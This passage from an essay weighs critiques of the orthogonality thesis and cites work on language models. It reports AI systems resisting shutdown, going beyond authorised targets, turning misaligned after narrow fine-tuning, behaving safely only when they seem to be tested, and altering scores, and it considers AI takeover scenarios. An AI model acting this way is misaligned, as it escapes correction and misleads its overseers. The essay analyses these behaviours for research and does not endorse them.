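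Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists the belief that intelligence is all in the brain as one of four common fallacies about AI. It cites evidence that the brain structures that control thinking have rich links to those that control the senses and movement. Abstract concepts also seem to build on bodily ones, which may be why we talk about grasping an idea or giving someone a warm welcome. According to a summary of one of her talks in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she argues that it's difficult to understand the brain without considering its body and surroundings, a view that doesn't require any mysterious extra ingredient. She concludes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure rationality" separable from emotion and culture.

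That is true, but it is weak evidence against the orthogonality thesis, because until recently psychologists and neuroscientists could study only animal minds. Similarly, every animal known to zoologists in 1900 that flew under its own power used muscles, but powered flight without them was still possible. Mitchell was frank about the lack of proof in the 2019 essay, where she wrote "I can't prove it" of her belief that general intelligence can't be isolated from our apparent shortcomings.

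In one of her arguments, she quoted the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". People can't add up a shopping bill by feeding the numbers directly into their neurons, and a thinking machine might be equally unable to use its own circuits for arithmetic. Hofstadter was partly right, since language models have often made mistakes in sums that any pocket calculator gets right. But they can also write and run a short program, which lets them combine a flexible mind with a machine's speed and precision.

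Mitchell returned to the subject in *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a 2022 essay in Quanta Magazine. She argued that people could not easily insert goals into a generally intelligent system, and that its goals would have to develop through its own social and cultural upbringing. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that developers can't simply insert goals, and their case for alien goals begins there, but they disagree with Mitchell about what goals would develop instead.

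Even if a mind has to acquire knowledge and values together, it might be able to combine the same knowledge with many different values. Children learn about the world and learn to speak at the same time, and each helps the other, but a child's intelligence doesn't determine whether they will speak Finnish or Thai. Likewise, a human upbringing gives everyone some values, but it has produced both saints and torturers. Mitchell's evidence makes it doubtful that one could build a mind first and choose its values later, but it doesn't show that the values would be good.

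### Heylighen's argument from the frame problem

Mitchell argues mostly from what human minds are like. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen makes the bolder claim that any intelligent system, living or artificial, needs values to think effectively.

His argument starts from the frame problem, the difficulty of telling which of countless facts and consequences are relevant to a decision. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, so it could go in roughly 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, different ways. This is more than the number of particles in the universe. Language is far worse. If an answer is 500 words long and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, the number of possible answers is

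10,000⁵⁰⁰ = (10⁴)⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰

Faster computers would hardly help. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe checked 10⁴⁰ answers a second for 10¹⁸ seconds, more than twice the age of the universe, together they would check 10¹³⁸ answers. That would cover every possible answer of 34 words, but not every answer of 35.

An agent can't list all its options, so something must narrow them down before it chooses the best. Heylighen thinks an animal's values do this. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. Its eyes pick out dangers and opportunities and largely ignore the background. Its values therefore shape what it notices and learns, as well as how it uses its knowledge.

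Language models avoid the problem in a similar way. They learn from human writing which words are likely to come next, so they can consider only a few plausible continuations. Heylighen argues that because most authors follow ordinary moral norms, a model learns these norms along with the facts. A model that has to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will probably write that it is wrong or evil, and will almost certainly not write that it is a type of motor sport. Because the same process selects for what is correct and what is acceptable, Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

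Heylighen then imagines asking a language model to design a system that maximises paperclip production. The model looks for suitable machinery and materials, and may invent a molecular technique that could in principle turn living tissue into paperclips. But it will never suggest using people, because nothing it has learned makes this a plausible next step. He puts the probability of that suggestion at zero, except perhaps for a model trained on text about Bostrom's thought experiment.

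Heylighen thinks that a developer who forced the machine to judge every step only by the number of paperclips it led to would take away the filter and leave the machine paralysed. It would never finish planning, so it could not go on to conquer anyone. To eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, sunspots, nesting birds and every living person. It would need a strategy for each and would have to check how the strategies affected one another. For example, replacing wood with metal deals with the termites but increases the risk of rust.

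### Searching without checking everything

Heylighen's count proves that no machine can examine every possibility, but a machine can be dangerous without doing so. Chess has too many possible games for any computer to check, yet Deep Blue beat the world champion. AlphaGo Zero is an even better counterexample, because its only goal was to win at Go and this did not paralyse it. It learned which moves were worth considering by playing against itself, without any human games to copy.

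Heylighen anticipates part of this reply. He points out that rules of thumb for chess don't help with much else. The only widely applicable method he mentions is hill-climbing, in which a system keeps taking whatever step seems to improve its position. The system has to estimate whether each step leads in the right direction, and Heylighen thinks this requires a value system.

Intelligence depends on values in one sense, but "value" has two meanings here. It can mean a number that guides a search, such as an estimate of how likely a move is to win, or a moral value, such as concern for other people. The frame problem shows that an agent needs good estimates of its progress, and a paperclip maximiser could estimate its progress towards paperclips. Showing that an agent also needs concern for people would take a separate argument.

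A small program called AlexNot is further evidence that search can work without learned human values. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). It solves visual puzzles without a neural network by trying out short programs, improving the promising ones, and using built-in pattern-matchers to direct the search. It got 13.33% on a public set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. The score is low, and people designed what guides the search, so AlexNot supports only the modest point that a program can search a huge number of options without moral norms.

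A machine could also cope with the obstacles without listing them all, as managers of real paperclip factories do. They deal with the most likely problems and keep some money in reserve for the others. Spare money, energy and equipment are most useful to an agent that can't foresee what it will need them for, so the frame problem would give a machine an extra reason to gather resources, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

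### One sense of relevance, many goals

Heylighen could accept all this and still argue that the language models people build have absorbed human values. This version of his argument is stronger because it concerns real systems.

In *Orthogonality*, another part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give the standard reply that good drivers can steer to different destinations. Knowing what is relevant is also a skill that can serve different goals. A burglar and a security consultant who walk round the same house, for example, will both notice a loose window.

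Language models are unusually good at adapting to different contexts. A model that condemns killing in one conversation can write a convincing murderer for a detective story in the next, because it has also learned what is relevant to murder. Crime novels, court reports and military histories are full of criminal plans, although Heylighen thinks the texts models learn from are highly unlikely to include them. Whether a continuation is plausible depends on the context, so a filter for plausibility can't be relied on to exclude harm every time.

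Heylighen himself imagines an AI that tries to help a user who is about to be dismissed by looking for evidence to blackmail the user's boss with. He thinks developers can prevent such obvious wrongs by training models to refuse them, and they may well succeed in most cases. But if extra training is needed to rule out blackmail, the values the model learned from text were not enough. The probability of a harmful suggestion is then small at best, not zero. If one answer in a million contained a dangerous plan, a billion answers would contain about a thousand.

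Heylighen is right that learning from human writing makes some alien goals less likely. Researchers would need experiments to find out how well this influence survives further training.

The frame problem would also be just as hard for a benevolent machine. An AI with the goal of curing every disease would still have to deal with hurricanes, blackouts and software bugs. If the number of possibilities paralyses any agent with a far-reaching aim, this is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence could achieve much, rather than a reason to think that intelligence comes with good values.

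Heylighen would probably answer that the number of values an agent has is what matters. People want many things that partly conflict. When hungry, they eat freely, and when less hungry, they remember that they wanted to lose weight. Heylighen thinks these conflicts make people adaptable, because no single concern guides their behaviour for long, and other concerns count against extreme plans. An obsession, even with curing disease, would make any agent less flexible.

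Perhaps so, but an agent could have many values and still be alien. The barn-painting AI that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, for example, has a mixture of odd drives. These could direct its attention and restrain one another, as Heylighen describes, without including any concern for people. His argument counts against the paperclip maximiser, but hardly at all against such an AI.

### Something at stake

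Heylighen's other main argument comes from a theory of life in which living things are autopoietic, or self-producing. A cell constantly makes the molecules and membranes it is made of, and it dies if this process stops. To keep going, it has to take in food and keep out poison. Heylighen thinks the difference between good and bad began as the difference between what sustained this process and what threatened it. A river in a drought does nothing to find more water, but a thirsty animal will travel far to reach a water hole. Living things also had to compete for resources, so natural selection gave many of them a desire to dominate their rivals.

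An AI, by contrast, produces answers for other people. If the electricity fails, Heylighen writes, it just stops, and does nothing to restore the supply. Its goals come from its users, and developers select it for usefulness, which tends to make it submissive or even sycophantic. Giving it a robot body would not be enough to change this, in his view, because metal and plastic don't need constant renewal as living tissue does. (For Mitchell, the body matters mainly to intelligence. Heylighen regards today's language models as intelligent already, but without any goals of their own.)

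This is a good reason not to expect an AI to crave power as a chimpanzee or a would-be emperor does. But the usual argument for hostility doesn't assume this. Russell's robot has no metabolism, and somebody else gave it its goal, but it still resists being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. Heylighen has to return to the frame problem to explain why an assigned goal would not lead to this kind of behaviour, so his theory of life adds less to the case than it first seems to.

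He also assumes that usefulness and self-preservation conflict. They often do, but a company might prefer an agent that resumes its work after a crash to one that waits for help. Systems can also overstep their instructions without a drive to survive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a test in which models faced difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Neither model is alive, so something else must explain the difference.

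Heylighen's two arguments are also in tension. If a language model can absorb kindness from human writing, it should be able to absorb ambition and fear of death from the same writing. If Heylighen replied that, in a machine, these are only patterns of words with no real drive behind them, the same would be true of kindness, which he relies on to stop the machine from turning people into paperclips.

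Even on Heylighen's account, a machine could acquire selfish goals without a biological body. He warns against letting AI agents copy themselves, because if the copies varied, those best at spreading would become the most common and might end up competing with people for electricity.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet has also designed tests of the ability he thinks matters most, learning new skills efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the latest test, launched in March 2026. Each environment is a small puzzle game with at least six levels, on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and required that no level after the first should be winnable by a million random moves. A system scores well by needing few actions compared with people, and its thinking time between actions is unlimited.

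In the foundation's tests, people could solve every environment, while the best AI models scored below 1%. This result looked like strong support for the context-embedded view. The foundation argued that the models' reasoning was tied to the subjects they had learned about, in a way that human reasoning isn't.

The gap closed within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100% (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026), also on an adapted setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

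In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this made a large difference for an earlier model. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once it could keep its reasoning.

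This gives Chollet's view some support, because the same model did much better or worse depending on its surroundings, just as a person does worse at long division without pencil and paper. But GPT-5.6 Sol needed only two software settings to supply the missing context, not a body or a childhood.

Smaller systems have also done well. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. It used an open-source model on one graphics card, without internet access. It tried a few actions at a time, then recorded in files which rules it had confirmed and which guesses it had ruled out. Frieder did not train it on the test games. The winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, according to Faisal.

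These results bear directly on the frame problem. A player in ARC-AGI-3 has up to five keys, an undo button and 4,096 cells to click on, which allows up to 4,102 actions in a turn and about 10³⁶ sequences of ten turns. Checking them all is infeasible, yet GPT-6 Astra usually found a solution in fewer actions than people did. According to ARC Prize, it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. It worked out what was relevant by experimenting, and moral norms could hardly have helped it in these games.

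These results show that a machine can learn an unfamiliar task efficiently without a human body or instructions. Mitchell's 2019 forecast that general AI would take "many decades, if not centuries" now looks far too slow. But the results don't show that a machine could do this without human culture, since the models had learned from human writing before they saw the games. They also don't show what a model would want if it were free to choose. ARC-AGI-3 tests what its designers call goal-setting, but each game has a hidden winning condition, so the player has to discover a goal the designers set.

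The games are also much tidier than the world, because nothing in them changes until the player acts and the designers have already chosen the few available actions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, called GPT-6 Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Heylighen cites early evidence that AI agents still do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of practical computer tasks, so it is useful outside puzzle games but far from faultless. Case and Danger describe the next test in Chollet's series, ARC-AGI-4, as being about open-ended innovation.

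Heylighen expects extra reasoning to bring diminishing returns in open-ended settings, because nobody has enough reliable data to predict markets, societies or the weather very far ahead. He is probably right, but people face the same uncertainty. A machine competing with them for control would only have to cope with surprises better than they did, and it might have an advantage if it could quickly work out the rules of an unfamiliar situation.

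## Whether growing intelligence changes an agent's goals

Mitchell and Heylighen think that intelligence cannot be separated from values, and they expect this connection to make machines more humane. Other critics agree that the two are connected but do not find this reassuring. Jessica Taylor thinks that a mind's goals shift as it becomes more intelligent, though not towards any single goal. The philosopher Nick Land thinks they shift towards the pursuit of ever more intelligence.

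In the usual argument for catastrophe, a machine's goals could be alien because intelligence does nothing to prevent it. These critics argue that growing intelligence would itself move a mind's goals away from human ones. The same would apply to a machine that started out with humane goals, so giving it good values in training might not be enough.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

In 2024, Taylor proposed the obliqueness thesis, which she offered as an alternative to two other views. One is the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that creating an agent with a given goal is no harder than computing that goal. The other is what she calls the diagonality thesis, which holds that final goals converge as intelligence grows. She rejects both because she thinks an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and goals that stay the same. Her rough guess is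 that intelligence and values are only three degrees away from full convergence, whereas Aaronson had pictured a fairly large angle between them. She adds that it is unclear what question her guess answers.

Her first argument is that an agent's values change as its intelligence grows, because real minds are limited. The ideal agent of decision theory has a probability for every possible state of the world and a utility function over outcomes. Nobody could do the calculations this requires in a complicated world, so real agents get by with habits and rough preferences that fit no utility function. As an agent becomes more intelligent, it has reason to revise these to make them consistent, because others could exploit the inconsistencies.

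Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. It has to change to become consistent, but reversing any one of these preferences would be enough, so it could end up with any of three rankings, each with a different favourite. But a machine that already ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips is consistent, so Taylor's argument gives it no reason to change. The argument applies better to people, and probably to trained networks, than to a machine with an explicit goal.

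Taylor prefers to model a limited reasoner using logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It works like a betting market in which programs bet on statements and a theorem prover gradually settles the bets. For statements that the prover can never settle, the final prices can depend on how the market was set up, so thinking doesn't bring every reasoner to the same view. But until then the prices keep moving, as the market makes them consistent with its other prices. Taylor suggests that if the market included statements about what is valuable, their prices would move too.

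That is a good picture of someone who is unsure what they value. A designer could try to keep the goal out of the market, so that only predictions changed. Taylor doubts that this would last. She imagines a mind where one simple component scores possible futures while the others keep getting smarter. The smarter components might develop drives of their own and find ways round the scorer, much as people have found ways round the rewards that evolution gave them. If so, the machine would lose its original goal, but the failure of this one design wouldn't prove that no design could keep the goal.

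### Trading beliefs for utilities

Taylor also argues that an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal which parts of it are beliefs and which are goals. Suppose a stallholder has to choose between selling ice cream and selling umbrellas, and thinks sun and rain equally likely. Ice cream is worth 4 to her in the sun and 0 in the rain, while umbrellas are worth 1 and 2:

ice cream: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2

umbrellas: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5

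A second stallholder thinks there is an 80% chance of sun. To find utilities that would make her act like the first, multiply each of the first stallholder's utilities by her probability for that weather, and divide by the second's. This means multiplying by 0.625 for sun and by 2.5 for rain:

ice cream: 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 2

umbrellas: 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.5

Both women sell ice cream. The second is more confident that it will be sunny, but rainy days matter four times as much to her, relative to sunny ones, as they do to the first. A difference in values can offset a difference in probabilities like this for any decision and any two sets of probabilities, as long as neither person rules out something that the other thinks possible.

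Hardly anyone believes that a highly intelligent agent could hold just any set of beliefs. Taylor argues that if beliefs can be traded for utilities, the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is unlikely to be true of utilities either. She considers this argument weaker than her argument from limited minds.

The example also suggests a reply. Suppose both women hear a forecast that is nine times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. The first now puts the chance of rain at 90% and the second at about 69%. Both switch to umbrellas, which each now values 4.75 times as highly as ice cream. The forecast changed their beliefs but not their utilities. So wherever one initially draws the line between beliefs and utilities, learning from evidence doesn't have to change the utilities. The trade-off does show that nobody can work out an agent's goals from its behaviour without assuming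 something about its beliefs.

Taylor applies the same idea to Yudkowsky's argument from payment, in which aliens pay people to make paperclips. The story replaces a desire for paperclips with a belief about the aliens, and people would revise that belief as they became more intelligent. They would wonder whether the aliens were honest and what the aliens would accept as a paperclip. A defender can answer that an agent that simply wanted paperclips would have no beliefs about aliens to revise. But the agent would still have to decide what counts as a paperclip.

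### Goals in a new ontology

That decision gets harder when an agent's ontology changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a hypothetical agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. Its new model of the world may not include atoms, so it can't plan until it works out what its goal now means.

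An agent that cares only about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, avoids this crisis, because the inputs stay the same whatever it learns about their source. Growing knowledge may therefore most disrupt goals about the outside world, including any goal that involves caring for people. This fits Christiano's suspicion that powerful systems might be able to pursue only goals about their sensory data.

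De Blanc proposed translating the old goal into the new model. His method, which applies to models with a fixed list of states, is to find one mapping from the new states to the old ones and another back. To test a pair of mappings, one translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action would do, and translates the prediction back. The closer the result is to the new model's own prediction, the better the mappings. The agent should also expect to see the same things in a state and its translation. Each new state then gets the value of the old state, or mixture of old states, it maps to.

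He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A computer search from random starting points found several possible translations. The best of ten runs matched the old ends with the new ones and split the new middle cell about equally between the two old middle cells. With this translation, the agent still valued the right-hand end at 1 and everywhere else at 0.

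If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second of the four cells, the same translation would give the new second cell a value of 1 and the new middle cell a value of about 0.5. The translation preserves a goal tied to an obvious landmark, but makes a goal less precise when it depends on something that is divided up differently in the new ontology. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large models.

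Hibbard points out that if the description of an agent's goal matches nothing in the model it learns, the agent either fails or goes on searching. A reader of the Arbital entry asked whether a powerful agent could have the goal of maximising phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The reader also wondered whether a paperclip maximiser would interpret "paperclip" more loosely once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think phlogiston and paperclips differed in this respect.

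Taylor doubts that this problem has a satisfactory solution. She thinks paperclips seem most relevant to a mind of roughly human intelligence, and would become a less natural category as a mind came to understand the world better. An agent's intelligence would then affect its goals through its ontology, contrary to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis.

But an agent can protect its goal while it updates its concepts. People went on wanting water after they learned that it was made of hydrogen and oxygen, and went on buying tables after they learned that solid objects are mostly empty space. A paperclip maximiser would have every reason to translate its goal carefully, since a careless translation would lead to fewer paperclips by its present standards. Its present goal might not settle which borderline cases count as paperclips, but the maximiser would be no less dangerous to people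 however it decided them.

The borderline cases matter much more for a machine that is meant to care about people. If it came to think of a person as a pattern of information, it might conclude that a stored recording was as good as a living human being. It could make this mistake while still trying to pursue its original goal.

### Reflection and symmetry

Taylor's argument from symmetry starts from the observation that people who think hard about ethics and decisions often reach conclusions others find strange. Some decide that a perfect copy of a brain would be as conscious as the original, or that most people are much too afraid of risk. They reach these views by noticing that two cases are alike in every way that seems to matter, or that one preference commits them to another.

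The economist Matthew Rabin gave an example of such a commitment in 2000. Suppose you would turn down a coin flip that could win you $110 or lose you $100, however rich you were. If you choose by a utility function over your total wealth, and always prefer more money to less, you must also turn down a coin flip that could lose you $1,000, even if you could win billions. Hardly anyone would accept that, so someone who sees the connection may start taking small bets. Taylor expects a superintelligence to notice many more such connections and adjust its values to fit them.

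The human evidence is hard to interpret, because people who already like tidy theories may be more likely to study these questions. A paperclip maximiser would have little in its values to make more uniform, since it already treats every paperclip alike. Human values are much less symmetrical. People care more about their own children than about other people's, and more about their own species than about others. If reflection tends to reduce these preferences, it could make a mind less human without making it stupid or malicious.

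Taylor compares influencing the far future to steering a boat in a current. People can't ignore the current, but they don't have to drift with it. She thinks having a large influence means accepting some of the changes in values that come with greater intelligence. A reader replied that unless all superintelligences end up with the same values, the values people give them matter as much as ever. This reply seems right, and it makes the obliqueness thesis closer to Yudkowsky's position than it first appears.

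### Land on the drive for intelligence

Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer* says that Land loathes the language of human rights and calls his right-wing critique of liberal humanism the Dark Enlightenment. One can reject these views and still consider his argument about intelligence. Malcolm Pollack quotes the main passage of Land's *Against Orthogonality* in a 2017 blog post, *Of Machines and Monkeys*.

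Land claims that Omohundro's drives, such as survival and acquiring resources, "exhaust the domain of real purposes", because nature has never produced a final goal "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value", meaning the overgrowth of something that was first valued as a means. For example, eating sweet food helped our ancestors to survive, and we now enjoy it for its own sake. Land considers the drive for more intelligence the most important, since intelligence helps an agent pursue everything else.

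Even if every final goal began as a means to something, it doesn't follow that only general-purpose means can be final goals. Our love of music and our love of our children may both have begun as ways to spread genes, but they are now different goals, and neither is a desire for more intelligence. If means regularly turn into ends, we should expect a great variety of ends. Pollack finds the claim about nature plausible, but thinks Land can't know that nothing outside nature gives us a purpose. Pollack adds that if nothing does, he is free to choose any goal, including loving his neighbour.

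An agent can use something as a means without coming to value it for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser could study physics only to make more paperclips, as the Arbital entry points out. Land's supporters reply that a mind can't be intelligent unless it is driven to think. That may be true, but the drive could come from wanting something else, as when a student studies only to become a doctor.

Land also rewrote the story of Gandhi and the pill. In his version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways that nobody could foresee without taking it. Land thinks refusing would be self-defeating, because we should trust nothing more than intelligence to tell us what is right. He also expects that those who refuse the pill will eventually lose out to those who take it. One critic objected that, rather than simply taking or refusing the pill, Gandhi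 could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first try to work out what keeping his values would involve.

The story does reveal a weakness in the idea that agents will always protect their goals. Suppose a pill would make a paperclip maximiser a hundred times as productive but had a 50% chance of erasing its goal. On average, taking the pill would yield fifty times as many paperclips, so the machine would take it. If it were then offered nine more pills on the same terms, it would accept each one for as long as it still wanted paperclips. The chance of its goal surviving all ten pills would be 1 in 1,024. An agent could make a series of gambles, each sensible by the standards of its goal, and almost certainly lose that goal. Nobody knows how often real improvements would carry such risks, and a cautious agent would go to considerable effort to reduce them.

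Land also argues from the history of life. Large, independent brains are rare and recent, and he takes this as a sign that evolution could hardly ever make a powerful mind serve purposes other than the mind's own. A simpler explanation is that brains use a lot of energy, and an animal with little culture to learn from may gain too little from a bigger brain.

### The cost of carrying a fixed goal

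A more moderate critic, Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*, thinks that physics, mathematics and computer science make some minds much more likely than others, and that certain ways of thinking surely dominate. Gillis complains that defenders of the orthogonality thesis admit this but have done little to work out what the limits are. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 post by the writer lumpenspace, tries to say where those limits lead. It restates Land's view as a prediction that competition will favour agents that value intelligence for its own sake.

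The post grants that a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly and ignore it. But a paperclip maximiser would have to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent through every change in its ontology, and go on caring about paperclips after learning that its goal was an accident of training. It would also have to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, while holding off rivals that had none of these burdens.

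Critics in the comments pointed out that the strong form is about how hard it would be to *design* an agent, given a deep understanding of intelligence. It doesn't imply that competition favours all goals equally, which would be obviously false. This is a fair defence of Yudkowsky's thesis, but it doesn't refute lumpenspace's prediction, because the argument for catastrophe is about systems that people train and that may have to compete.

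One of the supposed burdens is doubtful, because a machine could learn where its goal came from and still keep it, as people do with the drives evolution gave them.

How much the other burdens matter depends on their size, which the post doesn't estimate. In Christiano's sketch of a race between two projects, a 5% handicap made little difference, but the race was a single contest with a lot of luck. He called a loss of that size "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic", though he noted it would matter more if the luck averaged out over time. Suppose the same two projects compete over 100 periods, with fresh luck in each, and the one with the better average wins. The handicapped project would then win about 30% of the time, falling to about 5% over 1,000 periods. So lumpenspace is right that a small handicap could be decisive in a long enough struggle.

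That conclusion holds only if the computation needed to keep track of a goal grows with the agent. If it stayed fixed, it would soon be too small to matter. If keeping track of what counts as a paperclip takes a million steps a second, it uses 0.1% of the capacity of a machine that performs a billion steps a second, but only a billionth of the capacity of one that performs 10¹⁵.

A patient paperclip maximiser could also put off making paperclips. While it had rivals, it could devote all its resources to research, energy and defence, as an agent that valued intelligence for its own sake would. Competition would eliminate maximisers that switched to making paperclips too early, but not patient ones, because their behaviour would match that of agents that valued intelligence. Lumpenspace accepts that an agent can pursue science "for now" without valuing it, but doubts that this arrangement would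 survive repeated reflection and unforeseen events. It might not, but the post offers little evidence for that.

Competition may not favour a love of intelligence either. As Christiano suggested, the advantage might go to systems that want only to spread their influence. A commenter on the post gave the example of ants, which are very successful without being clever. If small agents can copy themselves very easily and steal useful tricks from one another, great numbers of them might outcompete a few brilliant ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants are not competing with us for control of the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This is a good answer for ants, but it works less well for software, which can change much faster than an insect can.

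The post also appeals to human history. Our ancestors' urge to explore the next valley has become a wish to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and a desire for status has led to rockets, abstract mathematics and, in some people, a ruinous obsession with chess. Goals seem to broaden when an intelligent species pursues them. But they have broadened in many directions at once, as Taylor's thesis predicts, and chess is not an obvious step towards more intelligence.

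### One dominant AI

If a single AI gained control before its rivals could, competition would no longer weed out inefficient goals. Lumpenspace calls this the "real crux", and answers that ruling without rivals would still be hard. The AI would have to repair itself, keep its copies and successors loyal, and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict. In the comments, lumpenspace adds that Rome and the British Empire each dominated a smaller world for a time but later declined.

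These tasks would require intelligence, but only as a means. A dominant AI that wasted 5% of its resources on an awkward goal would have no rival to take advantage of the waste. The empires are poor parallels, because they always had neighbours or rivals, and their rulers died and left power to people with different aims. An AI might be able to give copies of itself exactly the same goal and have them check one another. The more serious danger to its goal would be its own parts competing for its resources. Nobody knows how well a superintelligence could prevent that.

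A slow change in a machine's goals might not matter much to the people living under it. If the machine kept a foolish goal until it had taken control and used the Earth for its own purposes, a later shift towards loving intelligence would come too late to help anyone.

People would be no safer if Land's view were true from the start. A machine that wanted ever more intelligence could always use more matter and energy, unlike one with a modest goal, and it would have no special reason to leave any for us. Lumpenspace agrees that peaceful coexistence is unlikely. The post criticises the paperclip maximiser as "not alien enough", arguing that only humans would imagine a god with such a petty desire.

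Lumpenspace denies that such a future would be worthless. Even if human values are fragile, a universe full of growing understanding, agency and beauty might have value of its own. This could appeal to someone who values those things wherever they occur. But most people also want particular things to continue, such as their families, and nothing in the post suggests that these would.

The post lists several findings that would count against its view. One is that self-modifying systems keep the goals they inherit, without drifting towards a general desire for more options. Another is that agents with narrow targets routinely beat agents that pursue intelligence in complex environments. A third is that increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes of ontology. This last test could mislead, because a trained system may never have adopted its training target.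 If it later pursued something else, researchers would need to know its original goal before concluding that its intelligence had changed that goal.

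## What experiments on language models show

Researchers can't observe a superintelligence, but they can copy a language model, train the copies differently and give them all the same test. They measure dispositions, such as how often a model breaks a promise when that would help it finish a task, because they can't look up a model's final goal, if it has one. A change in dispositions is only indirect evidence of a change in goals, but most of the arguments so far have had no direct evidence either.

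### A little bad training

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics or politics. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On a selected set of eight questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AIs should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. In a second version, the users asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The model learned to write the same code but did not turn malicious elsewhere. Since the flaws were the same in both versions, the misalignment seems to have come from practice at deceiving the user.

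*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that researchers have since produced the effect in other models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. The models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so they have not simply lost their safeguards.

A very small change, called a rank-1 adapter, can make a language model broadly misaligned. A model stores its numbers in large grids. The adapter leaves these numbers unchanged and adds a correction made from a single column and a single row of new numbers. For a grid of 5,000 by 5,000, this means 10,000 new numbers next to 25 million old ones. The adapter can hardly have added or removed much knowledge, so this is good evidence that, in these models, much the same ability can go with very different values.

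This result is weaker evidence that ability can go with almost *any* values. The models began to talk like film villains, rather than valuing security flaws for their own sake or adopting a goal such as making paperclips. Their values shifted from what people recognise as good towards what people recognise as bad, presumably because the models had already learned this distinction from human writing. Goals picked at random from the enormous range that the counting argument considers would be very unlikely to resemble ordinary human wickedness so often.

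The result makes alien goals look less likely in models of this kind, but it also shows that a few thousand examples can undo good values. A malicious model with human motives would be no safer than a paperclip maximiser.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment was broad but showed up much more on some questions than on others. They could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity before the bad training. They also varied the pace of training to look for a model that learned the narrow task just as well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. Both findings fit the idea that the bad training works on connections the model already has.

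If so, the effects of good training might spread in the same way. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations from fields such as health and education. The improvement carried over to more than 50 benchmarks. This is encouraging, but a model that had only learned what graders reward would also do well on many benchmarks.

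A model's dispositions can also get worse without its scores falling. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments in which models learned shortcuts, such as behaving safely only when the situation looked like a test, or altering a score they could access. In some cases the ordinary measure of performance stayed the same or improved as the shortcut spread, so a developer who watched only that measure would not have noticed the problem.

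### Consistent preferences

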